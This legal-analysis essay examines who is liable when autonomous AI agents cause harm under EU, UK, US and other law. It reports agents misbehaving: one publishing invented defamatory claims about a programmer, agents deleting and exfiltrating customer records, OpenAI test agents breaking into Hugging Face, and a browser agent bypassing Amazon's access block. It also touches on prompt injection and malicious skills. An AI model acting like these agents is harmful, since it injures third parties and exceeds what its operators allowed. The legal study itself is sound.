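GitHub hosted the blog on which the agent MJ Rathbun attacked Scott Shambaugh. If Shambaugh lived in Germany, he could send GitHub a notice under the DSA. His best argument would be that the post contains invented details, because false statements of fact are easier to challenge than insults. But GitHub's staff cannot tell from the post alone which details are false, so a notice that merely says they are false might not make the illegality clear enough.

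German courts developed a procedure for this problem in a 2011 case about a blog hosted by Google. If a complaint is specific enough, the host forwards it to the author. If the author doesn't answer in a reasonable time, the host deletes the post. If the author gives a substantial reply, the complainant must provide more evidence. The procedure works partly because people who post anonymous lies often don't defend them. An agent that watches its inbox could send a fluent defence within minutes, and its operator might never read the complaint.

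A victim can also go to court. In 2019 the Court of Justice allowed an Austrian court to order Facebook to remove posts identical or equivalent to one already found defamatory. Such an order would help against an agent that keeps republishing the same accusation.

Removal doesn't compensate the victim, though. To seek compensation, Shambaugh would need the operator's name. German law allows a court to order a host to disclose an account holder's details in some defamation cases. GitHub's terms require a human to set up and take responsibility for any automated account, but a valid email address is enough to open one, so the order might produce only a throwaway address and some connection records.

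Hosts have less protection when a post breaches data-protection law. In December 2025 the Court of Justice held that a website could not use its immunity as a host to avoid its data-protection duties, in a case about an anonymous advertisement that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services. The ruling concerned a marketplace and especially sensitive information, so it may not extend to an ordinary attack on a programmer's character.

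### Section 230 and the author of an agent's words

American law protects hosts more strongly. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act bars courts from treating an online service, or a user of one, as the publisher of information that another person or entity provided. A complaint does not end the protection. In 1997 a federal appeals court held AOL immune even though it had allegedly been slow to remove false posts after the victim complained. Exceptions include federal criminal law and intellectual property law.

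The immunity extends to software marketplaces. In 2024 the federal appeals court for California upheld the dismissal of claims against Apple over a fake wallet app in its App Store that had stolen users' cryptocurrency. A victim of a malicious skill would probably lose against ClawHub for the same reason. A claim based on ClawHub's own statements has a better chance. One skill that installed password-stealing software had passed ClawHub's audit. If ClawHub told users the skill was safe, it provided that information itself.

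A defamatory post by an agent raises a newer problem. Section 230 protects a host only against liability for information from another "information content provider", which the statute defines as any "person or entity" responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the material. MJ Rathbun is software and is probably neither, so the host's protection depends on finding a person or entity behind it.

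GitHub hardly needs to know who was responsible for the post. It did not write the post, run the agent or supply the personality file, so someone else was responsible. A plaintiff could argue that text no person chose has no provider, so the immunity does not apply, but a court is unlikely to accept that a host loses its protection whenever a user's software acts unexpectedly. Immunity is harder to claim when a platform runs the agent itself. X, for example, could not easily describe posts by its own chatbot, Grok, as someone else's content.

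The operator might also try to claim the immunity, since it covers users. California's Supreme Court held in 2006 that it protects a person who reposts someone else's defamatory article online. MJ Rathbun's operator could argue that the model supplied the words and the operator's account only carried them. That argument would probably fail, because the operator set the agent's task, gave it a combative personality and told it to blog. These choices make the operator at least partly responsible for developing the post. A student like Jack Luo, who told an agent only to explore, would have a somewhat better argument.

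The model developer's claim to immunity is also weak. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have said it was not meant to protect companies from liability for what generative AI produces, and Justice Neil Gorsuch expressed a similar doubt during a Supreme Court hearing in 2023. Developers can argue that a model only reworks its users' instructions and material from the web. That argument is weaker when a model makes up a false story than when it repeats one from a newspaper, and Shambaugh says the agent presented invented details as fact. Even without immunity, the developer would be liable only if Shambaugh proved defamation, including that the developer was at fault and counts as having published a post that the operator's agent put online.

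In practice, he would start by suing an unnamed defendant and asking the court for a subpoena to GitHub. California courts require a plaintiff to produce evidence for the claim before they unmask an anonymous speaker. He could probably meet that test, but he would have to pay a lawyer to find out whether GitHub's records identify anyone.

### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet, whose optional Assistant can log in to a customer's Amazon account and shop there. Here the agent did what its operator wanted, but Amazon objected.

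PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* summarises Amazon's account of how the dispute began. Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got round it. Amazon twice told Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, that the access was unauthorised. On 31 October, Amazon's lawyer told Perplexity in *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025) to stop using agents to "covertly intrude" into Amazon's websites. Amazon sued a few days later under the federal hacking statute (the CFAA) and California's equivalent.

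Amazon had a strong precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the same appeals court let a platform revoke an outside company's access even though users had willingly shared their passwords. If the company continued after a cease-and-desist letter, its access was unauthorised. Perplexity could not simply rely on the court's ruling in *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, because the Assistant worked inside password-protected accounts. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) notes that *hiQ* concerned the copying of public data.

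On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction that barred Perplexity from using agents in Amazon's protected systems and ordered it to destroy the data it had obtained that way, according to Ticong's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. The ban never took full effect. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the appeals court paused it about a week later, and a three-judge panel lifted it in August.

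The panel treated the shopper as the one accessing the site because the hacking statute applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, and the Assistant is "a tool, not a person". The judges also considered how the tool works. According to Cooley, the Assistant takes screenshots on the customer's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for the next step. Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's. In the Facebook case, by contrast, the defendant's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook's platform.

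The panel also feared that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users of agents to criminal liability, according to McCarthy (2026) in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. It therefore applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal statute in the defendant's favour.

Who counts as "accessing" a shop's site depends heavily on where the agent runs. ChatGPT Agent runs its browser on OpenAI's servers, so OpenAI could be the one accessing the shop. OpenClaw usually runs on the operator's own machine, so its maintainers are fairly safe from this kind of claim, even if the agent buys the same item for the same customer. The shop may not care which computer sent the request. If companies respond by moving their agents onto customers' devices, they may find it harder to see what the agents are doing.

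Eric Goldman, the law professor who publishes McCarthy's article, adds that courts may now examine how much a software company helps its users, and treat the company as the responsible party once it crosses an "undefined and currently invisible line". He compares the case with a 2007 one in which Ticketmaster won against a company whose software let ticket brokers buy up scarce tickets.

Amazon asked the full appeals court to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" (quoted in the summary of Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case returned to the lower court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. The complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals judges something that evidence from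 its own servers contradicted, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). Evidence that those servers contacted Amazon's directly would undermine the August ruling, which was only a preliminary view on the facts then available.

Amazon is now relying more on contract. A footnote in the panel's ruling preserves its right to regulate access through its terms of service. But those terms bind Amazon's customers, and a retailer is unlikely to want to sue its own customers. To hold Perplexity liable, Amazon could argue that the company induced customers to break their contracts.

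### The customer agrees and the shop refuses

On 20 September, without waiting for a judgment, Amazon began blocking another agent, Meta's new assistant Muse, after Meta had declined to remove Amazon from the service. Customers saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent was breaking the terms they had accepted. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's shopping agents too.

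Amazon compares such agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is not very convincing, because a customer who sends an agent to Amazon already has an account there and could make the same purchase by hand. Amazon also says that Muse doesn't identify itself, seems to store customers' login details and bypasses the personalised parts of its shopping pages. Meta had already said that Muse cannot see people's passwords. The digital-rights group EFF told the appeals court that the user, not Perplexity, operates the tool. Judge Milan Smith wrote for the panel that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

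Amazon also has a commercial interest. EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* points to its advertising revenue, which agents threaten because they don't look at advertisements. In January 2026, small retailers complained that Amazon's own "Buy for Me" agent was offering their products without permission, and Amazon told them they could opt out.

A small website may need the right to refuse agents more than Amazon does. If an agent keeps reserving and abandoning a guesthouse's rooms, the owner has no engineers to detect it and may be unable to prove a loss that a court would compensate. A rule that a customer's consent always overrides the website's refusal would leave the owner worse off. Websites usually refuse automated visitors by asking them to stay away in a file called robots.txt. Amazon has used this file against two of OpenAI's bots,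 but EMARKETER notes that it isn't legally binding. Technical blocking works best against agents that identify themselves, so a company that labels its agent honestly risks losing access to a site that a competitor's disguised agent can still use.

European banking law settles a similar conflict in the customer's favour. Since 2018, banks in the EU have had to let payment and account-information companies access a customer's online account if the customer agrees. The company needs a licence or registration and must identify itself to the bank, which may refuse access only for objective reasons such as suspected fraud. An OpenClaw agent that logs in with its operator's password meets none of these conditions. It is also unsettled whether the agent counts as an outside company or as the customer's own tool. Online shops have no comparable rules, so an agent's access depends on their terms of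 service and blocking software.

### When a model developer closes the account

Hosted agents send every step of their reasoning through a model developer's servers, so the developer is unusually well placed to stop them. In September 2025 Anthropic detected what it believes was a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding agent to attack about 30 organisations around the world. Over the next ten days it banned the group's accounts as it found them and notified the affected organisations. No court could have acted that quickly, and a court order against the hackers would have had almost no effect.

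The best-known cut-offs of OpenClaw traffic were instead meant to reduce the load on providers' systems. In February 2026 Google restricted the accounts of subscribers who had connected OpenClaw to Antigravity, its coding service. Some, who paid about $250 a month, complained that they had received no warning. Google said the traffic was degrading the service for other customers, and offered a way to regain access to those who hadn't known they were breaking its terms. On 4 April Anthropic stopped letting people run OpenClaw on ordinary Claude subscriptions and required them to pay separately for that use, citing the strain such tools put on its systems.

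Neither company was trying to protect people like Shambaugh. Both had sold flat-price subscriptions, and agents that run all day use far more computing than a person typing questions. That is a legitimate reason to change the terms, but both companies also sell agents that compete with OpenClaw. On 10 April Anthropic briefly suspended the account of Steinberger, who by then worked for its rival OpenAI. It restored the account within hours, after he complained publicly, but an unknown customer would probably have waited longer.

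Under the DSA, if GitHub deletes an operator's blog in the EU, it owes the operator an explanation and a chance to appeal. A model developer that closes an operator's account may owe neither, because selling answers from a model is not clearly the same as storing a customer's material. The operator would still have any rights provided by the contract and general consumer law. Outsiders have even fewer rights. Shambaugh could have asked a developer to stop MJ Rathbun, but he couldn't know which one to ask, and no rule would have required it to answer.

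Automatic filters also make mistakes at critical moments, as when they stopped Hugging Face's staff from using commercial models to analyse the July break-in. A developer is a poor enforcer when it also operates the agents. OpenAI had turned off some of its safeguards, so they did not stop the attacking agents.

An operator with several accounts can keep an agent running after losing one. MJ Rathbun switched between models from different companies, so a ban by one of them would have slowed it at most. Tews and Kolpakov describe a project called Conway that aims to let agents pay their own expenses in stablecoins, cryptocurrencies meant to keep a steady value. Such payments may need no login or identifiable customer, which would leave a developer with fewer accounts or customers to ban.

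Private enforcement fails once an agent runs on downloaded weights, because no company has an account to close. A host such as Hugging Face can delete a model's page after a complaint, but copies already downloaded will keep working.

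## What do privacy, consumer and security rules demand of people who run agents?

Consumer and data-protection law put duties directly on whoever sets an agent running, however the agent works. These duties apply even if the agent runs on downloaded weights and no platform can switch it off. People who see no need for a new law on agents usually begin their case with these duties.

Britain's regulators come close to that view. They hold that an agent's autonomy does not diminish the responsibility of the organisation using it. Their shared forum, the DRCF, published its statement on personal agents and existing law on 30 October 2026. Neely (2026) reports in *AI agents* that Richard Nevinson, of the data-protection regulator (the ICO), said in October that autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance".

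### The agent as an employee

*Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, guidance published by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) in March 2026, is the most practical version of this position. Under it, a business is as responsible for its AI agent as it would be for an employee, even if another company designed or supplies the agent. The comparison with an employee works better in consumer law than in a vicarious liability claim, because the CMA looks at how the business treated its customers and doesn't have to show that the software itself committed a wrong.

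For example, a shop whose agent handles refunds should test before launch whether the agent respects customers' statutory rights and the shop's own returns policy. After launch, someone with suitable experience should regularly read the agent's exchanges with customers, and the shop should quickly correct the prompts if the agent keeps refusing valid claims. The shop should also tell customers that they are dealing with software if knowing this might affect their decisions.

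The guidance recommends keeping "a human in the loop". Its worked examples require only regular review, not approval of every refund, and a shop can manage that. Some customers will still lose money before a reviewer notices the problem, so the shop also needs a way to find and repay them.

RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) notes that the guidance is not legally binding, but the law behind it is, and the CMA can fine a business up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover. The CMA has been using its newer powers, and Cochrane's *Direct consumer enforcement* (2026) counts 20 investigations in 18 months and, since April 2026, over £11.8 million in fines and £2.3 million in redress. Those figures cover consumer cases of every kind, but they suggest that retailers should take the threat of enforcement seriously.

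When Meta launched its assistant Muse in Britain on 24 November, the person running the agent was also the consumer, so the CMA (2026) directed its demands at Meta. A supplier must explain what it means to give an agent more access or freedom, make the controls easy to use, and avoid surprises in its terms about who is responsible when something goes wrong. After several weeks of discussions, Meta changed its terms to make them fairer. This was a success for existing law, since the regulator got the change before launch and without going to court.

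The CMA could do this because Meta is a business that sells a product. Consumer law doesn't cover a hobbyist who gives away a framework, or a private person who runs it at home. It also does little for the people who receive an agent's messages, because they aren't buying anything.

### What the same regulators said about gaps

The DRCF sounded less sure earlier in the year. In its March paper, which it says is not policy, it warned that autonomy, opaque interactions between agents and cascading errors "may make it harder to establish responsibility" (quoted by the law firm Wiggin). MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026) summarises a blog post in which the DRCF said that agents were blurring liability, consent and user control.

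The forum had been talking to companies since October 2025 through its Thematic Innovation Hub (DRCF, 2026). According to MLex, firms wanted the regulators to coordinate and to base rules on outcomes and level of autonomy. They have some reason to want coordination. Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026) repeats the forum's example of a retail assistant that could concern all four regulators at once, and Ashurst worries that the four might expect different things of it.

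The two positions are compatible. When the regulators say that autonomy is no excuse, they mean they will pursue the organisation that put the agent to work. Gaps remain because a customer may not know what they consented to, an operator may be unable to recover its losses from a supplier, and a victim may be unable to tell which company's error started the chain of events.

In October the ICO said that the way developers train foundation models makes it technically difficult to comply with UK data-protection law, and that it was raising this with the government. It also called for evidence on agents to help it write guidance and a statutory code. Current law binds operators, but the ICO seems to think more work is needed.

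### An agent reads the mail

Suppose a teacher in Utrecht connects OpenClaw to a private mailbox and tells it to sort messages, draft replies and remember what matters. OpenClaw runs on the teacher's laptop and sends an American company's model the text of each email, including one from a cousin about a cancer diagnosis.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) puts most of its duties on the "controller", who decides why and how personal data is used. A "processor" handles data on the controller's behalf. The teacher chose the purpose and the software, so the teacher is probably the controller. The model developer may be only a processor if its terms limit it to answering requests. If the developer keeps the emails to train future models, it is pursuing its own purpose and becomes a controller for that use.

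OpenClaw's maintainers are probably neither controllers nor processors, because the mail never reaches them. The GDPR's recitals only encourage software producers to think about data protection. This is a significant gap, because OpenClaw's design determines how much mail the model reads and whether the agent stores its memories in plain text. A skill author who secretly copies the mailbox becomes a controller at that moment and breaks nearly every rule in the Regulation.

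#### The household exemption

The GDPR does not apply to a person's "purely personal or household activity", and its recitals give private correspondence as an example. The teacher can therefore read, file and forward the cousin's email without a legal basis or a privacy notice. This is probably still true when software does the filing. So the cousin has no complaint against the teacher under the GDPR, even though the diagnosis is now on a server in another country.

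The exemption does not cover companies that provide the means for household activities. The model developer still has to protect the cousin's data, and if it is a controller, it needs its own legal basis for using the data. Health data needs an additional justification, such as explicit consent, and the teacher can't consent for the cousin. A controller that gets data from someone else must normally inform the person concerned, with an exception where this would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. A developer that sees only a first name in a stranger's mailbox will surely rely on this exception, so the cousin won't know the company is involved, even though they have rights against it.

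The exemption also ends when the activity reaches the public. In 2003 the EU's Court of Justice refused it to Bodil Lindqvist, a Swedish church volunteer who had put details about colleagues on a web page, because anyone could read them. In 2014 the court refused it to a Czech homeowner whose security camera also filmed the street.

An agent could cross that line on its own. If the teacher's agent joined a social network for agents and mentioned the cousin's illness there, the publication would be outside the exemption. The teacher could argue that they never decided to publish anything and so never determined the purpose. A regulator would probably answer that the teacher gave the agent both the mailbox and the ability to post. No court seems to have settled the point. If the regulator is right, the teacher would go from having no duties under the GDPR to having dozens without doing anything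 new.

#### Sixty people want the flat

The teacher also lets out a flat, and sixty would-be tenants send payslips and copies of identity documents to the same mailbox. Renting out property has a connection to commercial activity, so the exemption doesn't cover these emails. The teacher is now an ordinary controller and has to:

- have a legal basis for using the applicants' data, and tell them what happens to it
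- use no more data than the task needs, and delete it when it is no longer necessary
- have a suitable contract with the model developer, if the developer is a processor
- secure the data, and report a breach to the authority within 72 hours unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk
- answer applicants who ask for a copy of their data, normally within a month

Some of these duties conflict with how people use OpenClaw. An agent that searches a whole mailbox to answer one question reads far more than the task requires. If a rejected applicant asks for deletion, the teacher has to look for their details in the mailbox, in the agent's memory files and in whatever the developer has kept. The teacher could solve much of this by spending an afternoon setting up a separate mailbox for the flat and a new agent with access to nothing else, but few private landlords are likely to think of it.

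Suppose the agent picks five people for viewings and turns the other 55 away. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract, but the person can then ask for a human to review it. Losing a home is a significant effect, but the landlord would certainly argue that losing the chance to view one flat among many is not, and might be right.

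The teacher can't avoid Article 22 just by clicking "approve" on the agent's list. Regulators require meaningful human involvement, and in 2023 the Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score is an automated decision when lenders draw strongly on it. In 2025 the Court added that a person can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, which a landlord who told the agent to "find me some good tenants" would have trouble providing.

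Article 22 of the GDPR already covers the recruitment company in Lyon that screens applicants with OpenClaw, although the AI Act's high-risk duties will not apply to the company until December 2027. Britain has loosened its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which allows most automated decisions if the organisation offers safeguards such as human review, with tighter limits for sensitive data.

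### The florist gets a second bill

Unlike the AI Act, the GDPR lets anyone who suffers damage from an infringement, including distress, seek compensation. Under Article 82, a controller avoids liability only by proving that it was "not in any way responsible". In 2023 the Court of Justice held that claimants must prove they suffered harm, but that the harm need not meet a minimum level of seriousness. It also held that after a breach, the controller must prove that its security was adequate.

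The florist in Cologne, whose bookkeeper's agent deleted 4,000 customer records and copied them to a criminal's server, gets nothing from this, because the GDPR protects the data of living people and the florist is a company. But its customers are people, and the florist is the controller of their data. In a 2024 case about data scraped from Facebook, Germany's Federal Court of Justice indicated that about €100 could be appropriate compensation for merely losing control of one's data. If all 4,000 customers won that amount, the florist would owe €400,000, more than twelve times its own loss of about €32,000.

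Most customers would never sue, and the florist might prove that it chose and supervised the bookkeeper properly. If the florist had to pay, it could claim a contribution from the bookkeeper, who apparently let a new company's model handle the data without permission. Still, because of the operator's carelessness, the florist has a deadline to report the breach and may face claims from its customers.

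OpenAI's position after its agents broke into Hugging Face is less clear. The GDPR has no general exclusion for testing before release, so the argument that dominates the debate about the AI Act doesn't arise. But someone would have to show that OpenAI determined why and how its agents used the personal data they took, and that the case fell within the GDPR's territorial rules. In Britain the ICO has made enquiries of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the government's AI Security Institute about their tests. Neely stresses that the ICO has only made enquiries and has found nobody in breach. The ICO also reported that ten of the largest model developers had changed their data-protection practices or promised to.

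### The Dutch warning

On 12 February 2026, about two weeks after OpenClaw became famous, the Dutch data-protection authority warned people and organisations not to run it or similar agents on systems that hold sensitive or confidential data. No fine or order over OpenClaw appears to have followed.

That is not very surprising. The authority could issue a general warning without making a finding against anyone, but to go further it would need a controller it could identify. The obvious candidates were hobbyists covered by the household exemption and maintainers who never received the data. Employers were a better target, but they may not know that an employee is running the program.

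The warning could still affect a later case. The GDPR requires security "appropriate to the risk", and a Dutch company that gave OpenClaw its personnel files in March would find it hard to argue that it had not been warned.

### Security duties on whoever sells the software

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) regulates businesses that supply the EU market with "products with digital elements", meaning software or hardware that connects to a device or network. An agent that someone installs on a computer or phone easily fits this definition, which covers foreseeable use as well as intended purpose.

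The CRA mostly excludes services that run entirely on a company's servers, but it covers remote processing that the maker designed and the product needs to work. It may therefore cover an agent and its servers when people use the agent through a phone app, but not when they use it through an ordinary web page. Perplexity's Comet browser would face stricter assessment than most software because the Act lists browsers as "important" products.

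For open-source software, the duties depend on who publishes it and whether they make money from it.

| Who | Probable position under the CRA | What they owe |
|---|---|---|
| Peter Steinberger, publishing OpenClaw unpaid in January 2026 | Outside the Act | Nothing |
| OpenClaw Foundation | "Open-source software steward" | A written security policy, cooperation with authorities and some reporting |
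| A company that sells an installable version of OpenClaw | Manufacturer | Secure default settings, security updates, checks on the free code it uses, and full reporting |
| Author of a free skill | Outside the Act | Nothing |
| Operator | User | Nothing |

A steward is an organisation that gives sustained support to free software intended for commercial use. Stewards have light duties, and authorities cannot fine them for breaking the Act. Lawmakers had good reason for this, since large companies depend on code that small foundations maintain with little money, and heavy duties might have driven those foundations out of Europe. The Foundation can therefore keep shipping a version of OpenClaw with the sandbox off, as it did in August, while a company that sells the same code will have to turn protective settings on.

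Under the CRA, manufacturers' reporting duties start on 11 September 2026, and almost everything else applies from 11 December 2027. When a manufacturer learns that someone is actively exploiting a flaw in its product, it must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of having a fix. Severe security incidents have the same first two deadlines. The reports go to a national cybersecurity team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the manufacturer must also tell affected users. These duties also cover products already on sale. The article that applies them to stewards takes effect only in December 2027, so the Foundation probably owed no reports this autumn.

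The duty to tell users goes further than anything the DSA requires of ClawHub, but it concerns flaws in the manufacturer's product and incidents affecting its security. A seller of an OpenClaw package might argue that its program worked as designed and that the customer installed a bad skill.

Prompt injection is harder to classify. The Act defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, and successful injections seem to qualify. Where their risk assessment makes the requirement applicable, manufacturers must also sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities. A strict reading could keep every current agent off the market, because no developer can fully prevent prompt injection. Regulators will more likely accept measures that limit the damage, such as requiring approval before an agent sends money. An approval step would have helped several OpenClaw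 users in 2026, but no one was required to include one.

### Advice from six agencies

The joint guidance that six cybersecurity agencies issued in spring 2026 is not binding. It advises organisations to use agents mainly for low-risk tasks, and by that standard the teacher's mailbox is a poor place to start. Most online services let people reset a forgotten password by email, so an agent that controls a mailbox, or an intruder who takes over that agent, can get into many of the owner's other accounts. A cautious reader of the guidance would avoid much of what made OpenClaw popular.

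The advice can gain legal weight through other rules. A court deciding whether a firm took reasonable care, or a data-protection authority deciding whether its security was appropriate, may consider what competent people recommended at the time. The shared recommendation of six national agencies is good evidence of that. It would count for less against a private user, because the agencies addressed organisations and few private users read government security papers.

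### The same software at work and at home

These rules are fairly demanding for a firm. The florist and the Lyon recruiter each have a registered address and customers or applicants who can complain, and they owe duties whether or not they understand the software. Meeting those duties is difficult because they depend on others to do it. A firm can test a refund agent before launch, but it can't inspect the model or make a volunteer fix the framework. A small firm's best protection is probably to buy an agent from a company that will be a manufacturer under the CRA and will sign a proper data-processing contract, or to give the agent very little access.

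A private operator owes much less, but the difference is smaller than under the AI Act. Suppose again that the operator of MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, lives in Lyon. The AI Act would probably not help Shambaugh, but the GDPR would apply, because its exemption for household activities does not cover a post that anyone on the internet can read, even if nobody makes money from it. He could ask the operator to correct or delete the invented details, complain to the French data protection authority and claim compensation. The operator might invoke the protection for journalism, which the Court of Justice ruled in 2019 could cover a man who had posted a video on YouTube, but that argument would be weak for a made-up account of a volunteer's motives.

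Authorities sometimes act against individuals. Spain's data protection authority has fined many people, often a few hundred euros, for home security cameras that filmed the street or a neighbour's property. These cases are easy to investigate because the camera is fixed to somebody's house. The GDPR's recitals allow a reprimand instead where a fine would be a disproportionate burden on a private person. That seems right for someone who set up an agent badly and stopped it as soon as it misbehaved. A reprimand would be harder to justify for an operator who left the agent running for six days after the attack.

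## What happens when an agent's actions cross national borders?

An AI agent can cause damage on a different continent from its operator, while running on a server in a third country and using a model from a fourth. Several legal systems may then apply at once, and the victim needs one that works at every stage, from filing the claim to collecting the money.

Suppose a consultant in Recife, Brazil, rents a server in Singapore and installs OpenClaw, an agent framework started by an Austrian programmer. The consultant connects it to a Chinese company's model, which the company runs in Singapore, and tells the agent to collect prices from suppliers of machine parts. The agent finds a leaked password for a Stuttgart supplier's cloud storage, logs in to look for a price list and overwrites the supplier's order files, which are stored in a data centre near Dublin. Restoring the files costs €60,000.

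### Finding a court

The firm starts with only the address of a server in Singapore. The hosting company may refuse to name its customer without a court order, and Singapore's courts have been wary of granting such orders for lawsuits that will be brought abroad.

If the consultant lived in the EU, the Brussels I bis regulation would determine which courts could hear the claim. For most defendants outside the EU, the regulation leaves the question to national law. Section 32 of the German Code of Civil Procedure lets a claimant sue where the wrong was committed, which can be where the defendant acted or where the harm first occurred. The consultant acted in Brazil, and the files were in Ireland. The firm lost money in Stuttgart, but courts are reluctant to let claimants sue at home on that basis alone. In *Kronhofer* (2004), decided under an earlier version of the EU rules, the EU's Court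 of Justice rejected that argument from an Austrian investor who had lost money held in Germany.

The firm could reply that only its staff in Stuttgart used the files, so the harm occurred there, when they could no longer open them. A German judge might accept this. Otherwise the firm could sue in Ireland or in Brazil, whose courts will hear a claim against anyone who lives there. Brazil normally requires claimants from abroad to put up security for costs if they own no land or buildings in the country.

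OpenClaw's Austrian origin makes almost no difference. A country doesn't gain jurisdiction over a program's users because somebody wrote the first version there.

### Choosing the law

A German court that accepts the case may still have to apply another country's law. For most claims between parties who have no contract, the EU's Rome II Regulation requires courts to apply the law of the country where the direct damage occurs, regardless of where the defendant acted or where indirect consequences occurred. The direct damage was to files in Ireland, so a German judge might have to decide a dispute between a German firm and a Brazilian consultant under Irish law.

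This rule works well for a car crash, because the car's location is clear. But a cloud company may keep copies of a file in both Dublin and Frankfurt and move them without telling the customer. The applicable law could then depend on a storage setting that nobody at the firm has checked. Rome II allows a court to apply the law of another country that is "manifestly more closely connected" with the case, and the firm could use this exception to argue for German law. That argument is risky, because under German law the firm would face the Cologne florist's difficulty with data stored on someone else's disk.

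A claim that the Chinese developer's model was defective would follow a different rule. The first option under that rule is the law of the country where the injured party is based, provided the product was marketed there, so German law would probably apply.

Rome II does not cover defamation or violations of privacy. If the programmer Scott Shambaugh lived in Germany and the operator of the agent that attacked him were in Brazil, German national rules would determine which country's law applied. The default under those rules is the law of the country where the defendant acted, but the victim can insist on the law of the country where the harm occurred.

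A Brazilian judge would apply Brazil's own rule instead of Rome II. That rule refers to the country where the obligation arose, so the parties would again have to argue about where the events took place. If the judge decided on Brazil, the firm might have a good case, because Article 927 of the Brazilian Civil Code imposes liability without fault on people whose regular activity, by its nature, puts others at risk. It is unsettled whether running an agent is such an activity.

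### Records in three countries

The firm also has to show what the agent did and what the consultant had told it to do.

| Record | Who holds it | Where | How the firm might get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ins to the storage account | Cloud company | Ireland | Ask, as the company's customer |
| Agent's instructions and memory files | Consultant, on a rented server | Singapore | Formal request from a German court to Singapore |
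| Text sent to the model | Chinese developer | Singapore, perhaps with copies in China | Formal request to Singapore or China |
| Messages to the agent | Consultant, on a phone | Brazil | Formal request, or an order in a Brazilian lawsuit |

The formal requests go through the Hague Evidence Convention of 1970, to which Germany, Singapore, China and Brazil belong. Under it, a court in one country asks an authority in another to collect particular evidence. The process often takes months, and many members, including Singapore and China, refuse or limit requests for broad disclosure of documents before trial. By the time a request arrives, the consultant may have cancelled the server, or OpenClaw may have rewritten its own memory files.

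The choice of model also affects what evidence the firm can obtain. If the consultant had used an American model, the firm could have asked a US federal court to order the developer to hand over records for a German case. US law allows this even when the lawsuit is entirely foreign.

Police can move faster, because since 18 August 2026 authorities in one EU state have been able to order a service provider in another to produce data for a criminal case, usually within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency. The rule also covers foreign hosting companies that serve European customers. But German law punishes unauthorised access and the deletion of data only if they are intentional. The police would probably suspect an ordinary hacker at first, which is enough to start collecting records. If the records then show that the consultant only wanted a price list, the criminal case may fail. The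 firm's lawyer could still ask to see the police file and use it in a civil claim, so reporting the crime would be worthwhile even if nobody is charged.

### Collecting from a defendant in Recife

A German judgment has no force in Brazil until the Superior Court of Justice recognises it. The court checks, among other things, whether the consultant received proper notice and whether the judgment violates Brazilian public policy, but it doesn't rehear the dispute. The firm would then have to find assets to seize.

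The Hague Judgments Convention of 2019, a treaty meant to simplify this, has bound the EU since September 2023. It would not help here even if Brazil joined, because its main provision on harm outside a contract covers death, injury and damage to tangible property, and only if the defendant acted in the country that gave the judgment. Deleted files are not tangible property, and the consultant acted in Recife. The convention also excludes defamation and privacy, so Shambaugh couldn't use it either.

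With €60,000 at stake, a sensible lawyer would probably advise suing in Recife from the start or claiming on the firm's insurance. The Chinese developer has far more money than the consultant, but suing it would raise the same problems of proof as the florist's claim.

### How far the EU's claims extend

European regulators can act even if the firm doesn't sue. The EU's AI Act and its data-protection regulation (the GDPR) apply to some companies that have no office in Europe.

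The AI Act covers providers who put a system or model on the EU market, wherever they are based. It also covers foreign providers and professional users when "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". A regulator might argue that the agent's commands were output used in Ireland, though the phrase seems intended for cases like a foreign company that scores European job applicants. Even if that argument succeeded, the consultant would have almost no obligations under the Act, because collecting prices is not a high-risk use.

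The GDPR covers foreign organisations that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour. The consultant did neither, even if the order files contained customers' names. But the Stuttgart firm is covered and may have to report the breach.

The Chinese developer is a more realistic target. If it sells its model in the EU, it must document the model and normally appoint a representative there, who gives regulators someone to write to. (A developer that releases its model under a free licence needs no representative unless the model poses systemic risk.)

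A law that applies to a foreign company can still be hard to enforce. In 2022 the Italian, Greek and French data-protection authorities each fined Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company, €20 million for collecting photographs of people from the web. The Dutch authority fined it another €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview maintained that the GDPR did not apply to it. The Dutch authority said the earlier fines had not changed the company's conduct and that it was looking into whether it could hold the directors personally liable.

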